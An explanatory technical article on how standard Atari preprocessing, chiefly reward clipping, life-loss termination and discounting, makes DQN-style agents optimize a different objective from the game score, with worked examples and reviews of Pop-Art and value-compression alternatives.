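# How standard Atari preprocessing changes what reinforcement learning agents optimize

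## How Atari agents are trained and how they are scored

Atari preprocessing is the set of changes that researchers make to Atari 2600 video games before training a reinforcement learning agent on them. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. In an Atari game, the obvious reward is the points scored. The usual preprocessing limits each reward to the range from −1 to 1, ends a training episode when the player loses a life, repeats each chosen action for several frames and stops play after a fixed time. These settings came into wide use with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent that DeepMind presented in 2013 and, in an extended version, in *Nature* in 2015. However, researchers report results in the game's original points, so they train an agent on one task and score it on another. How much the difference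 matters varies greatly from game to game.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Almost all of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). The ALE is a common interface through which agents can play dozens of games on Stella, an open-source emulator of the Atari 2600. The console, which dates from 1977, has a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, 128 bytes of working memory, and a joystick with nine positions and a button, which makes 18 possible actions. The emulator produces 60 frames per second when run in real time.

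A layer of code in the ALE turns each game into a learning problem by computing a reward for each frame, typically the change in score since the previous frame, and detecting when the game is over. An episode runs from the first frame after a reset until the game ends or reaches an optional frame limit.

Atari games appealed as a benchmark partly because outsiders had written them for people to enjoy, so researchers could not design the tasks to favour their own methods. Preprocessing reduces that independence, because researchers change the rewards and when episodes end to suit a learning algorithm.

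Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, writes that researchers increasingly see the ALE as "saturated", meaning that further gains in score are hard to find, but that it is one of the most used benchmarks in the field. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, still call it the primary reinforcement learning benchmark. *AtariBench* (2026) reuses 20 of its games to test vision-language models.

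### Reward, return and the Q-learning target

At each step the agent receives an observation (here, screen images), picks an action and gets a reward $r$. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. A good policy has to look beyond the next reward, so reinforcement learning works with the return, a sum of all the rewards still to come. The first account of DQN comes from Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who shrink each reward according to its delay before they add it to the return:

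$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\,T-t}\, r_T$$

Here $t$ is the current step, the game ends at step $T$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The default in *DQN 3.0*, the source code that DeepMind released alongside the 2015 paper, is $\gamma = 0.99$. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much.

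Atari games do not discount later points, and the reasons for doing so in training are practical. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally score better when they maximize the discounted sum, even though researchers evaluate them on the undiscounted one. Discounting also removes any incentive to put off scoring.

DQN is a form of Q-learning. It estimates a quantity $Q(s,a)$: the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. Given accurate estimates, playing well is simple, since the agent only has to take the action with the highest value. The estimates rest on an identity known as the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the state that follows:

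$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

An action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. DQN uses a neural network to estimate $Q$ and treats the right-hand side as a target for the left. For each recorded experience, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

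and the update changes the network's weights so as to shrink the squared error $(y - Q(s,a))^2$.

This target includes only one real reward. The network's own current estimate stands in for all later rewards, a practice called bootstrapping. This lets the agent learn from a single step without waiting for the game to finish. Over many updates, a distant reward comes to affect the estimates for earlier states.

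Bootstrapping also makes the target depend heavily on whether the software marks the next state as terminal. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and the network estimates the value of the best next action as 5. The target is $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$ if the next state is not marked as terminal and 1 if it is, even though the screen can be identical in both cases. *DQN 3.0* implements this in one line of code, which multiplies the bootstrapped value by one minus the terminal flag.

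Setting that flag is correct when the task itself ends and no more reward is possible, which researchers call termination. Truncation is an outside interruption, such as a time limit, when more reward would have followed if play had continued. Gymnasium, the software library that connects *AtariBench* to the ALE, returns a separate flag for each.

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on random batches of 32 experiences, drawn from a replay memory of the most recent million frames, because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data. To make the agent explore, they had it choose every action at random at first, then gradually fewer over the first million frames, until one action in ten was random. The function in *DQN 3.0* that records an experience limits the reward before storing it, so later updates cannot use the game's original points.

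### Why DQN trained on a modified game

Mnih and colleagues wanted one network design and one set of hyperparameters (numbers such as the learning rate, which researchers fix before training) to work on seven different games. This was difficult because point values differ widely between games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that rewards in Pong stay between −1 and 1, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600 points. The size of an update depends on the size of the error, so a learning rate that suits Pong could make training unstable in Ms. Pac-Man. The problem is worse in deep networks. According to the paper's analysis of ordinary gradient descent, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers.

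DQN handled differences in score scale between games by clipping rewards. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged. This bounded the error signal and made it easier to use one learning rate for all games. They clipped rewards "during training only" and tested on the unmodified games. They also warned that clipping might hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Machado and colleagues report that some earlier agents instead divided every reward by the first non-zero reward they received, which keeps the proportions between rewards but assumes that the first one is typical.

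Frame skip was meant to save computation. The agent chooses an action once every $k$ frames, and the emulator repeats that action in between. Emulating a frame takes far less computation than running the network, so the agent can play roughly $k$ times as many games in about the same time. Mnih and colleagues used $k = 4$ on all games but one, which gives 15 decisions per second. Earlier agents by Bellemare and colleagues acted every five frames.

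The 2015 version of DQN introduced life-loss termination. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and the training code marks the loss of each life as terminal even though the game continues. The rationale, according to Machado and colleagues, is that agents often have trouble learning what losing a life means if episodes end only at game over. During evaluation, DQN still played the whole game.

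The frame cap is older than DQN. Bellemare and colleagues originally needed it because a few games might otherwise never end, such as Tennis, where an agent can stall forever by never serving. They stopped episodes after 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. Many later papers allow 108,000 frames, or half an hour.

DQN also converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks four recent frames so that the network can detect motion. These steps affect how hard the game is to learn, but they don't change the rewards or when an episode ends.

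### Two sums over the same game

Let $p_i$ be the points the game awards on frame $i$. Let $N$ be the last frame of the game, $k$ the frame skip and $L$ the number of decisions the agent makes before it next loses a life. The figure that papers print and the figure that training pushes up are then two different sums over the same play:

| | Raw score | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$ | $\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^{t}\, \mathrm{clip}(p_{kt+1} + \dots + p_{kt+k},\, -1,\, 1)$ |
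| Size of a reward | counts in full | at most 1 either way |
| Delay | makes no difference | shrinks the reward by $\gamma$ per decision |
| Unit of time | one frame | one decision, or $k$ frames |
| Where the sum stops | end of the game | next lost life |

A frame cap can cut either sum short. Papers average the raw score over many episodes, and the training objective is also an expected value. The table counts the training objective from the start of a life, but the same expression, restarted at $t = 0$, applies from every state the agent reaches. Q-learning optimizes this sum indirectly, by improving estimates of the largest expected value it can take and using those estimates to choose actions.

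In an invented game with two lives, an agent earns 10 points on its first decision and 200 points 100 decisions later, then loses a life. It earns 50 more points in its second life, for a raw score of 260. If training clips each reward to 1 and treats the loss of a life as the end of the episode, the objective from the start of the game with $\gamma = 0.99$ is $1 + 0.99^{100} \approx 1.37$. The 200-point reward contributes about a third as much as the 10-point reward, and the second life contributes nothing.

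The training objective and the game score are on different scales. If the reward for each decision is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the training objective cannot exceed $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$, however long the game lasts. The 2013 DQN's average game score on Beam Rider was 4,092.

The training objective is a proxy for the game score, and it works as long as play that raises it also raises the score. Results from 2013 suggest that it often did. Mnih and colleagues trained their agent on clipped rewards, and it still beat all previous methods on game points in six of the seven games, all except Space Invaders, and beat an expert human player in three.

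Published results tables hold only raw scores, so readers cannot easily check where the proxy fails. Mnih and colleagues did track something closer to the training objective by plotting DQN's average predicted $Q$ value over a fixed set of states during training. They liked this curve because it rose smoothly while the score fluctuated. However, it showed the network's estimate of the return, not the return the agent went on to collect, and they used it to follow progress, not to compare methods. Castro observes that the undiscounted total reported in papers is "a different objective" from the one most agents optimize. Castro allows that this difference may even be useful as a kind of test condition, but says papers should report the discount factor used in training alongside the one used in evaluation, which is normally 1 for Atari.

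### Normalized scores

Unequal point scales cause trouble in reporting too. An average over raw scores would mostly reflect whichever games hand out the most points, so researchers rescale each game before they combine them. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), which covers 26 ALE games, follows the usual formula, here written as a percentage:

$$\text{human-normalized score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

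Random play gets 0% and a reference human gets 100%. That human is normally the games tester whom DeepMind employed for the 2015 paper, which is a modest standard. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world record in the tester's place:

$$\text{record-normalized score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{|\text{record} - \text{random}|}$$

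In Breakout, random play scores 1.5 points, the human tester 30.5 and the record holder 864. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent, a descendant of DQN called Rainbow-IQN, averaged about 175.5 after 200 million frames of training, or 174 points above random play. Its human-normalized score is therefore $174 / 29$, or 600%, while its record-normalized score is $174 / 862.5$, or about 20%. The Breakout record is about 3,000% on the human-normalized scale, below the median of about 4,400% for world records across the games with a known record.

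Both formulas only shift and rescale the raw score, so they never change which of two agents ranks higher within a game. Clipping, which addresses the same differences in scale during training, can change that ranking.

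## Reward clipping: counting rewards instead of adding up points

Clipping replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}(r,-1,1) = \max(-1,\ \min(1,\ r))$$

Clipping leaves a reward between −1 and 1 unchanged and moves any other reward to the nearer of those two values. Atari games award points in whole numbers, so every gain becomes 1 and every loss becomes −1, whatever its size, and zero stays zero. The 2013 rule of Mnih and colleagues gives the same result on Atari games and would differ only for fractional rewards such as 0.5.

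Researchers still train agents this way. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) clips rewards to −1, 0 or 1 for learning but reports all its scores in raw points.

Let $r_t$ be the points from one decision, added up over any skipped frames. With clipping, the sum that training pushes up is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathrm{sign}(r_t) \;=\; \sum_{t:\, r_t > 0} \gamma^t \;-\; \sum_{t:\, r_t < 0} \gamma^t$$

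With clipped rewards, the agent optimizes the discounted number of gains minus the discounted number of losses. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe this as optimizing the frequency of rewards instead of their sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the resulting policy can be sensible under the clipped reward but a poor way to play the real game.

Clipping also changes how an agent chooses between uncertain rewards. Q-learning works with expected values, and the expected clipped reward of an action is the probability of a gain minus the probability of a loss. Suppose a shot at a near target hits 60% of the time for 10 points, and a shot at a far target hits 50% of the time for 100 points. The far shot is worth 50 points on average and the near one 6. After clipping, the near shot is worth 0.6 and the far one 0.5, so the agent learns to take the near shot.

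### When clipping changes the best policy

Clipping does no harm if all non-zero rewards in a game have the same size $c \geq 1$. Then $\mathrm{clip}(r,-1,1) = r/c$ for every reward, so clipping divides every policy's return by $c$. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) states the general result that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant $\alpha$ multiplies the optimal action values by $\alpha$. The best action in each state therefore stays the same. In Pong, $c = 1$, so clipping leaves the rewards unchanged.

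Clipping is harmless if all rewards are the same size. It is also harmless if they differ in size but the policy that collects the most rewards also collects the most points. This might be true of a shooting game where the player does best by hitting every target. Van Hasselt and colleagues call the frequency of rewards a good heuristic for Atari, but one that may not carry over to other problems.

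The trouble starts when an agent has to choose between a few large rewards and many small ones. Suppose one plan brings $x$ rewards of size $b$ and another brings $y$ rewards of a smaller size $a$, at about the same times. The first plan earns more points if $bx > ay$. The second has the higher clipped return if $y > x$. Both are true, and clipping reverses the preference, whenever

$$1 < \frac{y}{x} < \frac{b}{a}$$

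One reward of 200 is worth more than three rewards of 10, by 200 points to 30, but after clipping the three small rewards are worth more, by 3 to 1. Here $b/a = 20$, so clipping reverses the order for any number of small rewards from 2 to 19. Discounting restores the correct order only if the small rewards come much later. If the 200 points come immediately and the three small rewards come after 10, 20 and 30 decisions, the clipped returns with $\gamma = 0.99$ are 1 and about 2.46.

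Losses raise the same problem. If a player gains 1 point and loses 100 on separate decisions, the score falls by 99, but the clipped rewards cancel. Discounting gives slightly more weight to whichever comes first. With a discount factor of 0.99, gaining 1 point now and losing 100 points ten decisions later has a clipped return of $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.10$, so an agent trained on clipped rewards would prefer this sequence to receiving no rewards.

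### Ghosts and dots in Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man the player steers through a maze eating dots, and eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible for a short time. Van Hasselt and colleagues put the value of a dot at 25 points, while *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de la Cruz, Du and Taylor, 2019) puts it at 10. The scoring list in Arcade History's *Ms. Pac-Man [Model CX2675]*, a catalogue entry for the Atari 2600 cartridge, supports 10 and includes nothing worth 25. It gives 50 points for an energy pill, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 for the first to fourth ghosts, and between 100 and 5,000 for bonus items.

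Eating four ghosts in a row earns 3,000 points, as much as eating 300 dots, but after clipping it counts only as much as eating four dots. A banana, the most valuable item, is worth as many points as 500 dots, but after clipping it counts the same as one dot.

One might object that chasing a ghost doesn't use up any dots, so the agent could have both. It could, but the chase delays the dots, and discounting makes that delay expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can eat a dot every two decisions for as long as it likes. It could instead spend ten decisions catching the first ghost and then go back to eating dots at the same pace:

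| | Eat dots | Catch the ghost first |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted points | 503 | 626 |
| Discounted clipped reward | 50.3 | 45.4 |

The detour pays in points and loses after clipping. For the clipped objective the ghost is just one more dot, and it arrives late.

This agrees with what van Hasselt and colleagues observed. Their Double DQN agent, a variant of DQN trained on clipped rewards, showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, whereas a version trained on unclipped rewards learned to chase ghosts.

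### The Bowling case

Bowling is a well-known example of clipping leading an agent to play badly. Toromanoff and colleagues report that "the agent learns to avoid striking or sparing", which means knocking down all ten pins with the first ball of a turn (a strike) or with two balls (a spare). They argue that perfect play, which consists of ten strikes in a row, brings a single reward of 300 that clipping cuts to 1, so the agent collects more clipped reward by knocking pins down one by one.

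The game doesn't award points that way. It has ten turns, called frames, with two balls each. According to Farama's *Bowling* documentation page, a perfect score of 300 takes 12 strikes, as in real bowling, where a strike in the last turn earns two extra balls. *Deep TAMER* (2017) reports that the Atari game allows no extra balls, which would limit the score to 270. But Toromanoff and colleagues list a world record of 300, which would be impossible under that rule.

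In Bowling, the timing of the points matters more than the maximum. According to *RUDDER* (2018), the game gives a reward only at the end of a turn, so an agent can't collect a separate reward for each pin. Clipping sets that reward to 1 whether the player knocked down one pin or nine. According to *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), when the player clears all the pins in a turn, the game gives no points until the end of the next turn, when it adds them to the points for the next turn.

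This delay means that clipping can discourage strikes after all, although for a different reason from the one Toromanoff and colleagues gave. A strike earns 10 points plus the pins from the next two balls. Compare two turns of nine pins each with a strike followed by a turn of nine pins:

| | End of first turn | End of second turn | Total points | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine pins, then nine pins | 9 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
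| Strike, then nine pins | 0 | 19 + 9 = 28 | 28 | 1 |

The strike earns ten more points but one fewer reward, because it merges two score increases into one. A spare does the same. If the game adds the points for each strike at the end of the turn in which its bonus becomes known, even a perfect game's 300 points arrive as seven rewards of 30 and a final one of 90. That makes eight rewards after clipping, fewer than the ten from ten turns that each leave a pin standing.

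An agent therefore maximizes the clipped objective by hitting at least one pin in every turn without ever clearing them all. The number of pins it hits otherwise makes no difference. Pohlen and colleagues make the same point with a simplified one-throw game, where any policy that hits at least one pin is optimal after clipping. In the full game, an agent that is optimal under clipping can score anywhere from 10 to 90 points.

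Published scores fall within that range. Toromanoff and colleagues' Rainbow-IQN averaged about 29 points in Bowling after 10 million frames of training and about 30 after 200 million. Xiao and colleagues quote 70.5 as the best published result for Double DQN.

However, these scores are weak evidence that agents learn to avoid strikes. Random play averages 23.5 points, only about six fewer than Rainbow-IQN scored after training, so an agent that had learned almost nothing about Bowling would score about the same. Toromanoff and colleagues include the Bowling example in a list of possible reasons for failure, which they offer as intuition.

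Discounting could also produce the same behaviour without clipping. In raw points, discounted to the end of the first turn, the two nine-pin turns are worth $9 + 9\gamma^n$ and the strike is worth $28\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of decisions in the second turn. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the strike is worth less once $n$ exceeds about 74. At four frames per decision, that is about 300 frames, or five seconds of play. *RUDDER* gives the length of a turn as more than 200 frames, so a real turn could easily exceed 300.

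Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay, and their experiment shows that an agent can learn to clear the pins even when its game rewards are clipped. They showed recordings of the agent's play to a human operator, who marked actions and states as good or bad. A neural network learned to predict these marks. The agent then received its clipped game reward, plus 0.2 whenever it took the action that the network predicted was best and 0.1 whenever it reached a state that the network predicted was good. It averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than the human expert. A score of 187 requires strikes or spares, since ten turns without them bring at most 90 points. But the feedback both rewarded good throws sooner and supplied information about their quality that clipping had removed, so we can't tell from this result how much of the original failure was due to the delay and how much to clipping.

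### Rewards that look alike

Castro argues that clipping makes the rewards in Atari games partially observable. A problem is partially observable if the agent can't see everything about the current state, so that different states can look the same to it. Atari games are already like this without clipping, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. With clipping, a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 also look identical to the agent, even though they may come from very different situations in the game. Castro calls this an aliasing effect.

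Clipping changes the Q-learning target. Suppose two actions bring rewards of 1 and 1,000, and in both cases the network estimates the value of the best next action as 5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the unclipped targets are 5.95 and 1,004.95. Clipping reduces the reward of 1,000 to 1, so both targets become 5.95 and training pushes the estimates for both actions towards the same number.

The usual remedies for partial observability don't undo the effect of reward clipping. Frame stacking works for motion because the earlier images contain the missing information, but earlier rewards don't reveal a clipped reward's original size. A network might be able to read the score off the screen, but the training objective would still use only the clipped rewards.

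The rewards are partially observable only if the goal is the game's score. The clipped reward depends on the same game events as the original, so the clipped game is a well-defined problem with nothing about its rewards hidden. But researchers judge agents by the game's score, so Castro's description fits how they use the benchmark.

### Clipping errors and dividing by a constant

The 2015 version of DQN, as van Hasselt and colleagues note, also clipped the error $\delta = y - Q(s,a)$, known as the temporal-difference error, to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping the error amounts to replacing the squared error with the Huber loss, which Pohlen and colleagues define as

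$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta| \le 1 \\ |\delta| - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The slope of this loss is $\delta$ for small errors and 1 or −1 for large ones. An error of 200 therefore has no more effect on the estimate than an error of 1.

Error clipping limits the size of each update but does not change the target. Suppose an action always pays 200 points and then the game ends. With error clipping alone, the action's estimated value rises in small steps until it reaches 200, while with reward clipping it rises only to 1.

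If rewards are random, though, error clipping can distort the estimate too. Suppose an action pays 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, and again the game then ends. Its average value is 10, and that is where the squared error would settle. With the Huber loss, the estimate $q$ settles where the upward and downward pushes balance:

$$0.1 \times 1 = 0.9 \times q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.11$$

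An action that always gives 1 point would get an estimate of 1, nine times the first action's estimate, although its average reward is only a tenth as large. If training also clips rewards, the first action gives 1 or 0, its errors stay within the range, and its estimate settles at 0.1, the correct average of the clipped rewards. Removing reward clipping but keeping error clipping can therefore leave much of the distortion in place. Van Hasselt and colleagues turned off both in their unclipped runs.

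Dividing every reward in a game by the same positive number avoids both problems because, by the scaling result above, it can't change which policy is best. The number is hard to choose, though. Dividing by 5,000 would bring every reward on the Ms. Pac-Man list into the range from −1 to 1, but a dot would then be worth 0.002 and the first ghost 0.04, so the network would have to learn most of the game from very small differences. Researchers would also need to know the largest reward in each game before training began, which clipping doesn't require.

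## What happened when clipping was removed

To find out what an agent loses by counting rewards instead of adding up points, researchers have to train it on the game's own points and control the size of the updates in some other way. Several groups tried this between 2016 and 2022. Their agents often played quite differently from agents trained on clipped rewards, but they didn't reliably score more.

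### Rescaling the targets with Pop-Art

According to van Hasselt and colleagues, every version of DQN before their 2016 paper clipped rewards. Their alternative, Pop-Art ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the Q-learning targets.

The agent keeps a running average of its targets, $\mu$, and a running estimate of their standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how widely they spread. The network outputs a value $n(s,a)$ on a normalized scale, and the agent converts it back to points when it needs to:

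$$Q(s,a) = \sigma\, n(s,a) + \mu, \qquad n(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s) + b$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is what the lower layers of the network compute from the screen, and $w$ and $b$ are the last layer's weights and bias for action $a$. One update goes as follows:

1. The agent computes the target $y$ in points, from the unclipped reward and the discounted value of the next state.
2. It updates its statistics with a small step size $\beta$. The new average is $\mu' = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta y$. It averages $y^2$ in the same way to get $\nu'$, and the new standard deviation is $\sigma' = \sqrt{\nu' - \mu'^2}$.
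3. It changes the last layer to compensate for the new statistics: $w' = \dfrac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w$ and $b' = \dfrac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$.
4. It trains $n(s,a)$ towards the normalized target $(y - \mu')/\sigma'$.

Step 3 preserves the unnormalized outputs. Suppose $\mu = 20$ and $\sigma = 10$, and the network's normalized output for some action is 0.5, which means $10 \times 0.5 + 20 = 25$ points. A large reward elsewhere in the game then moves $\mu$ to 40 and $\sigma$ to 50. Without step 3, the same output would mean $50 \times 0.5 + 40 = 65$ points, although the agent has learned nothing new about that action. With step 3, the output becomes −0.3, which still means $50 \times (-0.3) + 40 = 25$ points.

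Van Hasselt and colleagues showed why this matters on a small prediction problem. They trained a network to read binary numbers that were all below 1,024, except for every thousandth, which was 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent needed a low learning rate to remain stable when the large number appeared, so it learned the small ones slowly. Rescaling without step 3 allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but each large number then made the predictions for small ones worse. Pop-Art kept the higher learning rate and avoided most of that damage.

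Pop-Art applies the same shift and positive scale to every value in a game, so it doesn't change which action has the highest value. It also removes the need to know a game's largest reward in advance, because normalized targets can never exceed $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ in size (about 100 for $\beta = 10^{-4}$), however many points the game awards. For ordinary gradient descent, van Hasselt and colleagues proved that Pop-Art produces the same outputs as a network that keeps its targets in points but divides the updates to its lower layers by $\sigma^2$. Without that division, doubling the targets would quadruple those updates.

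### Double DQN on 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared three versions of Double DQN on 57 games: one with the usual clipping of rewards and errors, one without either, and one that used Pop-Art instead. Each agent trained for 200 million frames per game. They took the best agent in each game and averaged its score over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes.

Gradient norms measure the size of each update to the network before the learning rate scales it down. With raw rewards and no Pop-Art, typical norms differed between games by a factor of more than a million. No single learning rate can suit such a wide range, which supports the original reason for clipping. Clipping reduced the difference to a factor of almost 10,000. The remaining variation probably arose because games also differ in how often they give rewards. With Pop-Art, typical norms ranged from roughly 1 to 20.

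In game points, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues report a median difference in human-normalized score of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34%. These small overall differences hide very large ones in individual games:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
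| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

The mean is unreliable, so the median is a safer summary, and it shows almost no overall effect. Recalculating from the paper's table of raw scores gives the same median but a very different mean. In Video Pinball, the human tester beat random play by only 1,411 points, so Pop-Art's loss of about 254,000 points is a drop of about 18,000% on the human-normalized scale. This game pulls the mean difference below −250%, and without it the mean is about +60%. Counting random play in Video Pinball as zero points reproduces the published +34%, which may be how the figure arose.

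In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent, which trained without clipping, hunted ghosts and scored almost twice as much as the clipped agent, as one would expect given how many points ghosts are worth. The games where the Pop-Art agent scored lower are harder to interpret. In Star Gunner it scored slightly less than random play, so it failed to learn the game rather than finding a different way to play well. The clipped scores also come from an earlier paper, so some of the smaller differences may reflect details of the runs rather than the removal of clipping.

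In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent, trained without clipping, scored 4,870 points, while the clipped agent scored 8,339. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and takes the player to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run.

Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor. Both agents used $\gamma = 0.99$, so they took account only of rewards within "a dozen or so seconds". At 15 decisions per second, a reward 12 seconds away is discounted over 180 decisions and counts about 16% as much as an immediate one. Without clipping, the mothership counts at its full value while later rewards count for little, which favors rushing for it. With clipping, the mothership counts no more than any other target, so the same discounting did less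 harm. Removing clipping brought the rewards closer to the game's scoring, but it also removed a distortion that had partly offset the effect of discounting in this game.

### Compressing the values

In 2018, Pohlen and colleagues also trained on unclipped rewards, but they had the network learn a compressed version of each value. They used the function

$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01$$

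The square root shrinks large values far more than small ones. Without the small term $\varepsilon z$, the curve would become almost flat at large values, and a tiny error in the network's output would translate into an error of a huge number of points.

| Value in points, $z$ | Compressed value, $h(z)$ | A reward of this size after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 199.0 | 1 |

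Compression narrows a ratio of 10,000 to 1 to about 470 to 1, but keeps the order.

The agent can't add a reward in points to a compressed value, so it undoes the compression, adds the reward and compresses the result:

$$y = h\!\left(r + \gamma\, h^{-1}\!\left(\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)\right)$$

Pohlen and colleagues call the corresponding update rule the transformed Bellman operator. Suppose an action earns 100 points and the network outputs 10.05 for the best next action, which represents another 100 points. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the action is worth $100 + 0.99 \times 100 = 199$ points, and the target is $h(199) \approx 15.13$.

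In a game without randomness, this leaves the best policy unchanged. If the network outputs $h(Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ is the true optimal value in points, then $h^{-1}$ recovers $Q^*$ and the target is again $h(Q^*)$, so training no longer changes the output. Since $h$ always increases, the action with the highest $Q^*$ also has the highest $h(Q^*)$.

Compression makes an agent too cautious about uncertain gains. In a game with randomness, the network learns the average of the compressed values, which differs from the compressed value of the average. Suppose one action scores 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise, another always scores 40, and the game ends after either. The first action averages 50 points, but its average compressed value is only $0.5 \times 10.05 \approx 5.02$. The certain 40 points compress to 5.80, so the agent chooses the second action.

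Compression still distorts the agent's objective much less than clipping does. In the earlier shooting example, clipping led the agent to choose a near target worth 6 points on average over a far one worth 50. Compression values the near shot at about 1.45 and the far shot at about 5.02, so the far shot correctly ranks higher.

Pohlen and colleagues also proved that training in games with randomness converges to a single answer if the discount factor $\gamma$ is small enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma$ must be below about 0.02. They used 0.999, so the proof doesn't cover their own agent. Castro notes that the Atari 2600 is deterministic by design, so the first result applies to it. But researchers now often add randomness by training with sticky actions, an ALE option that repeats the previous action with a set probability, usually 0.25.

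Pohlen and colleagues' full agent combined the compression operator with a longer time horizon, an extra loss term for stability and recordings of an expert player. Its larger version beat the average human score on 40 of 42 games. Because so much changed at once, that result is weak evidence about the effect of removing clipping. In a separate test on six games, they removed the compression and trained on ordinary targets in raw points. Training stayed stable, but scores were significantly worse. Pop-Art also did significantly worse than compression in this set-up. They suggest that the expert's high-scoring play reached the network before Pop-Art's statistics had adjusted to it. None of these variants clipped rewards, so the test doesn't show whether compression beats clipping.

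De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared two versions of A3C, an actor-critic agent that learns a policy directly, alongside a value estimate it uses to judge its actions. One version clipped rewards, and the other used raw rewards with Pohlen and colleagues' compression. Over 200 million frames, the unclipped version collected 21% more total reward in Asterix, 9% more in Space Invaders, 7% more in Name This Game and 3% more in Ms. Pac-Man. De la Cruz and colleagues count five wins for the unclipped version in six games, but their figures show a tie in Breakout.

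The sixth game was Pong, where the unclipped version collected 24% less reward. Clipping leaves Pong's rewards unchanged, but compression shrinks a value of 1 to 0.42. De la Cruz and colleagues think this slowed the spread of reward information to earlier states. Both versions ended at about 19.8 points, so compression delayed learning without lowering the final score.

The 3% gain in Ms. Pac-Man is small for a game often used to illustrate the harm of clipping. The gain was larger when the researchers first trained the network to imitate a human player. Total reward then exceeded the original clipped agent's by 33% when training still clipped rewards, and by 67% when it used raw rewards and compression. The researchers suggest that human players tend to go after edible ghosts, and that a clipped agent can't make use of this.

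### When counting rewards worked better

Clipping did better in a larger comparison by Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built an actor-critic agent that replaced several fixed Atari settings with parts that adapt during training. It used Pop-Art instead of clipping, adjusted its own discount factor, chose how long to hold each action and processed raw colour frames with a network with memory. They then put the fixed settings back one at a time, trained each version eight times on each of 57 games and compared median human-normalized scores.

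Training on raw rewards without Pop-Art went very badly, even though the agent's optimizer and a cap on gradient size should have given some protection. Pop-Art recovered much of the lost performance, but clipping still did significantly better overall. Clipping was the only fixed setting that clearly beat its adaptive replacement. But in Centipede and several other games, the clipped agent got stuck playing poorly and Pop-Art scored much higher.

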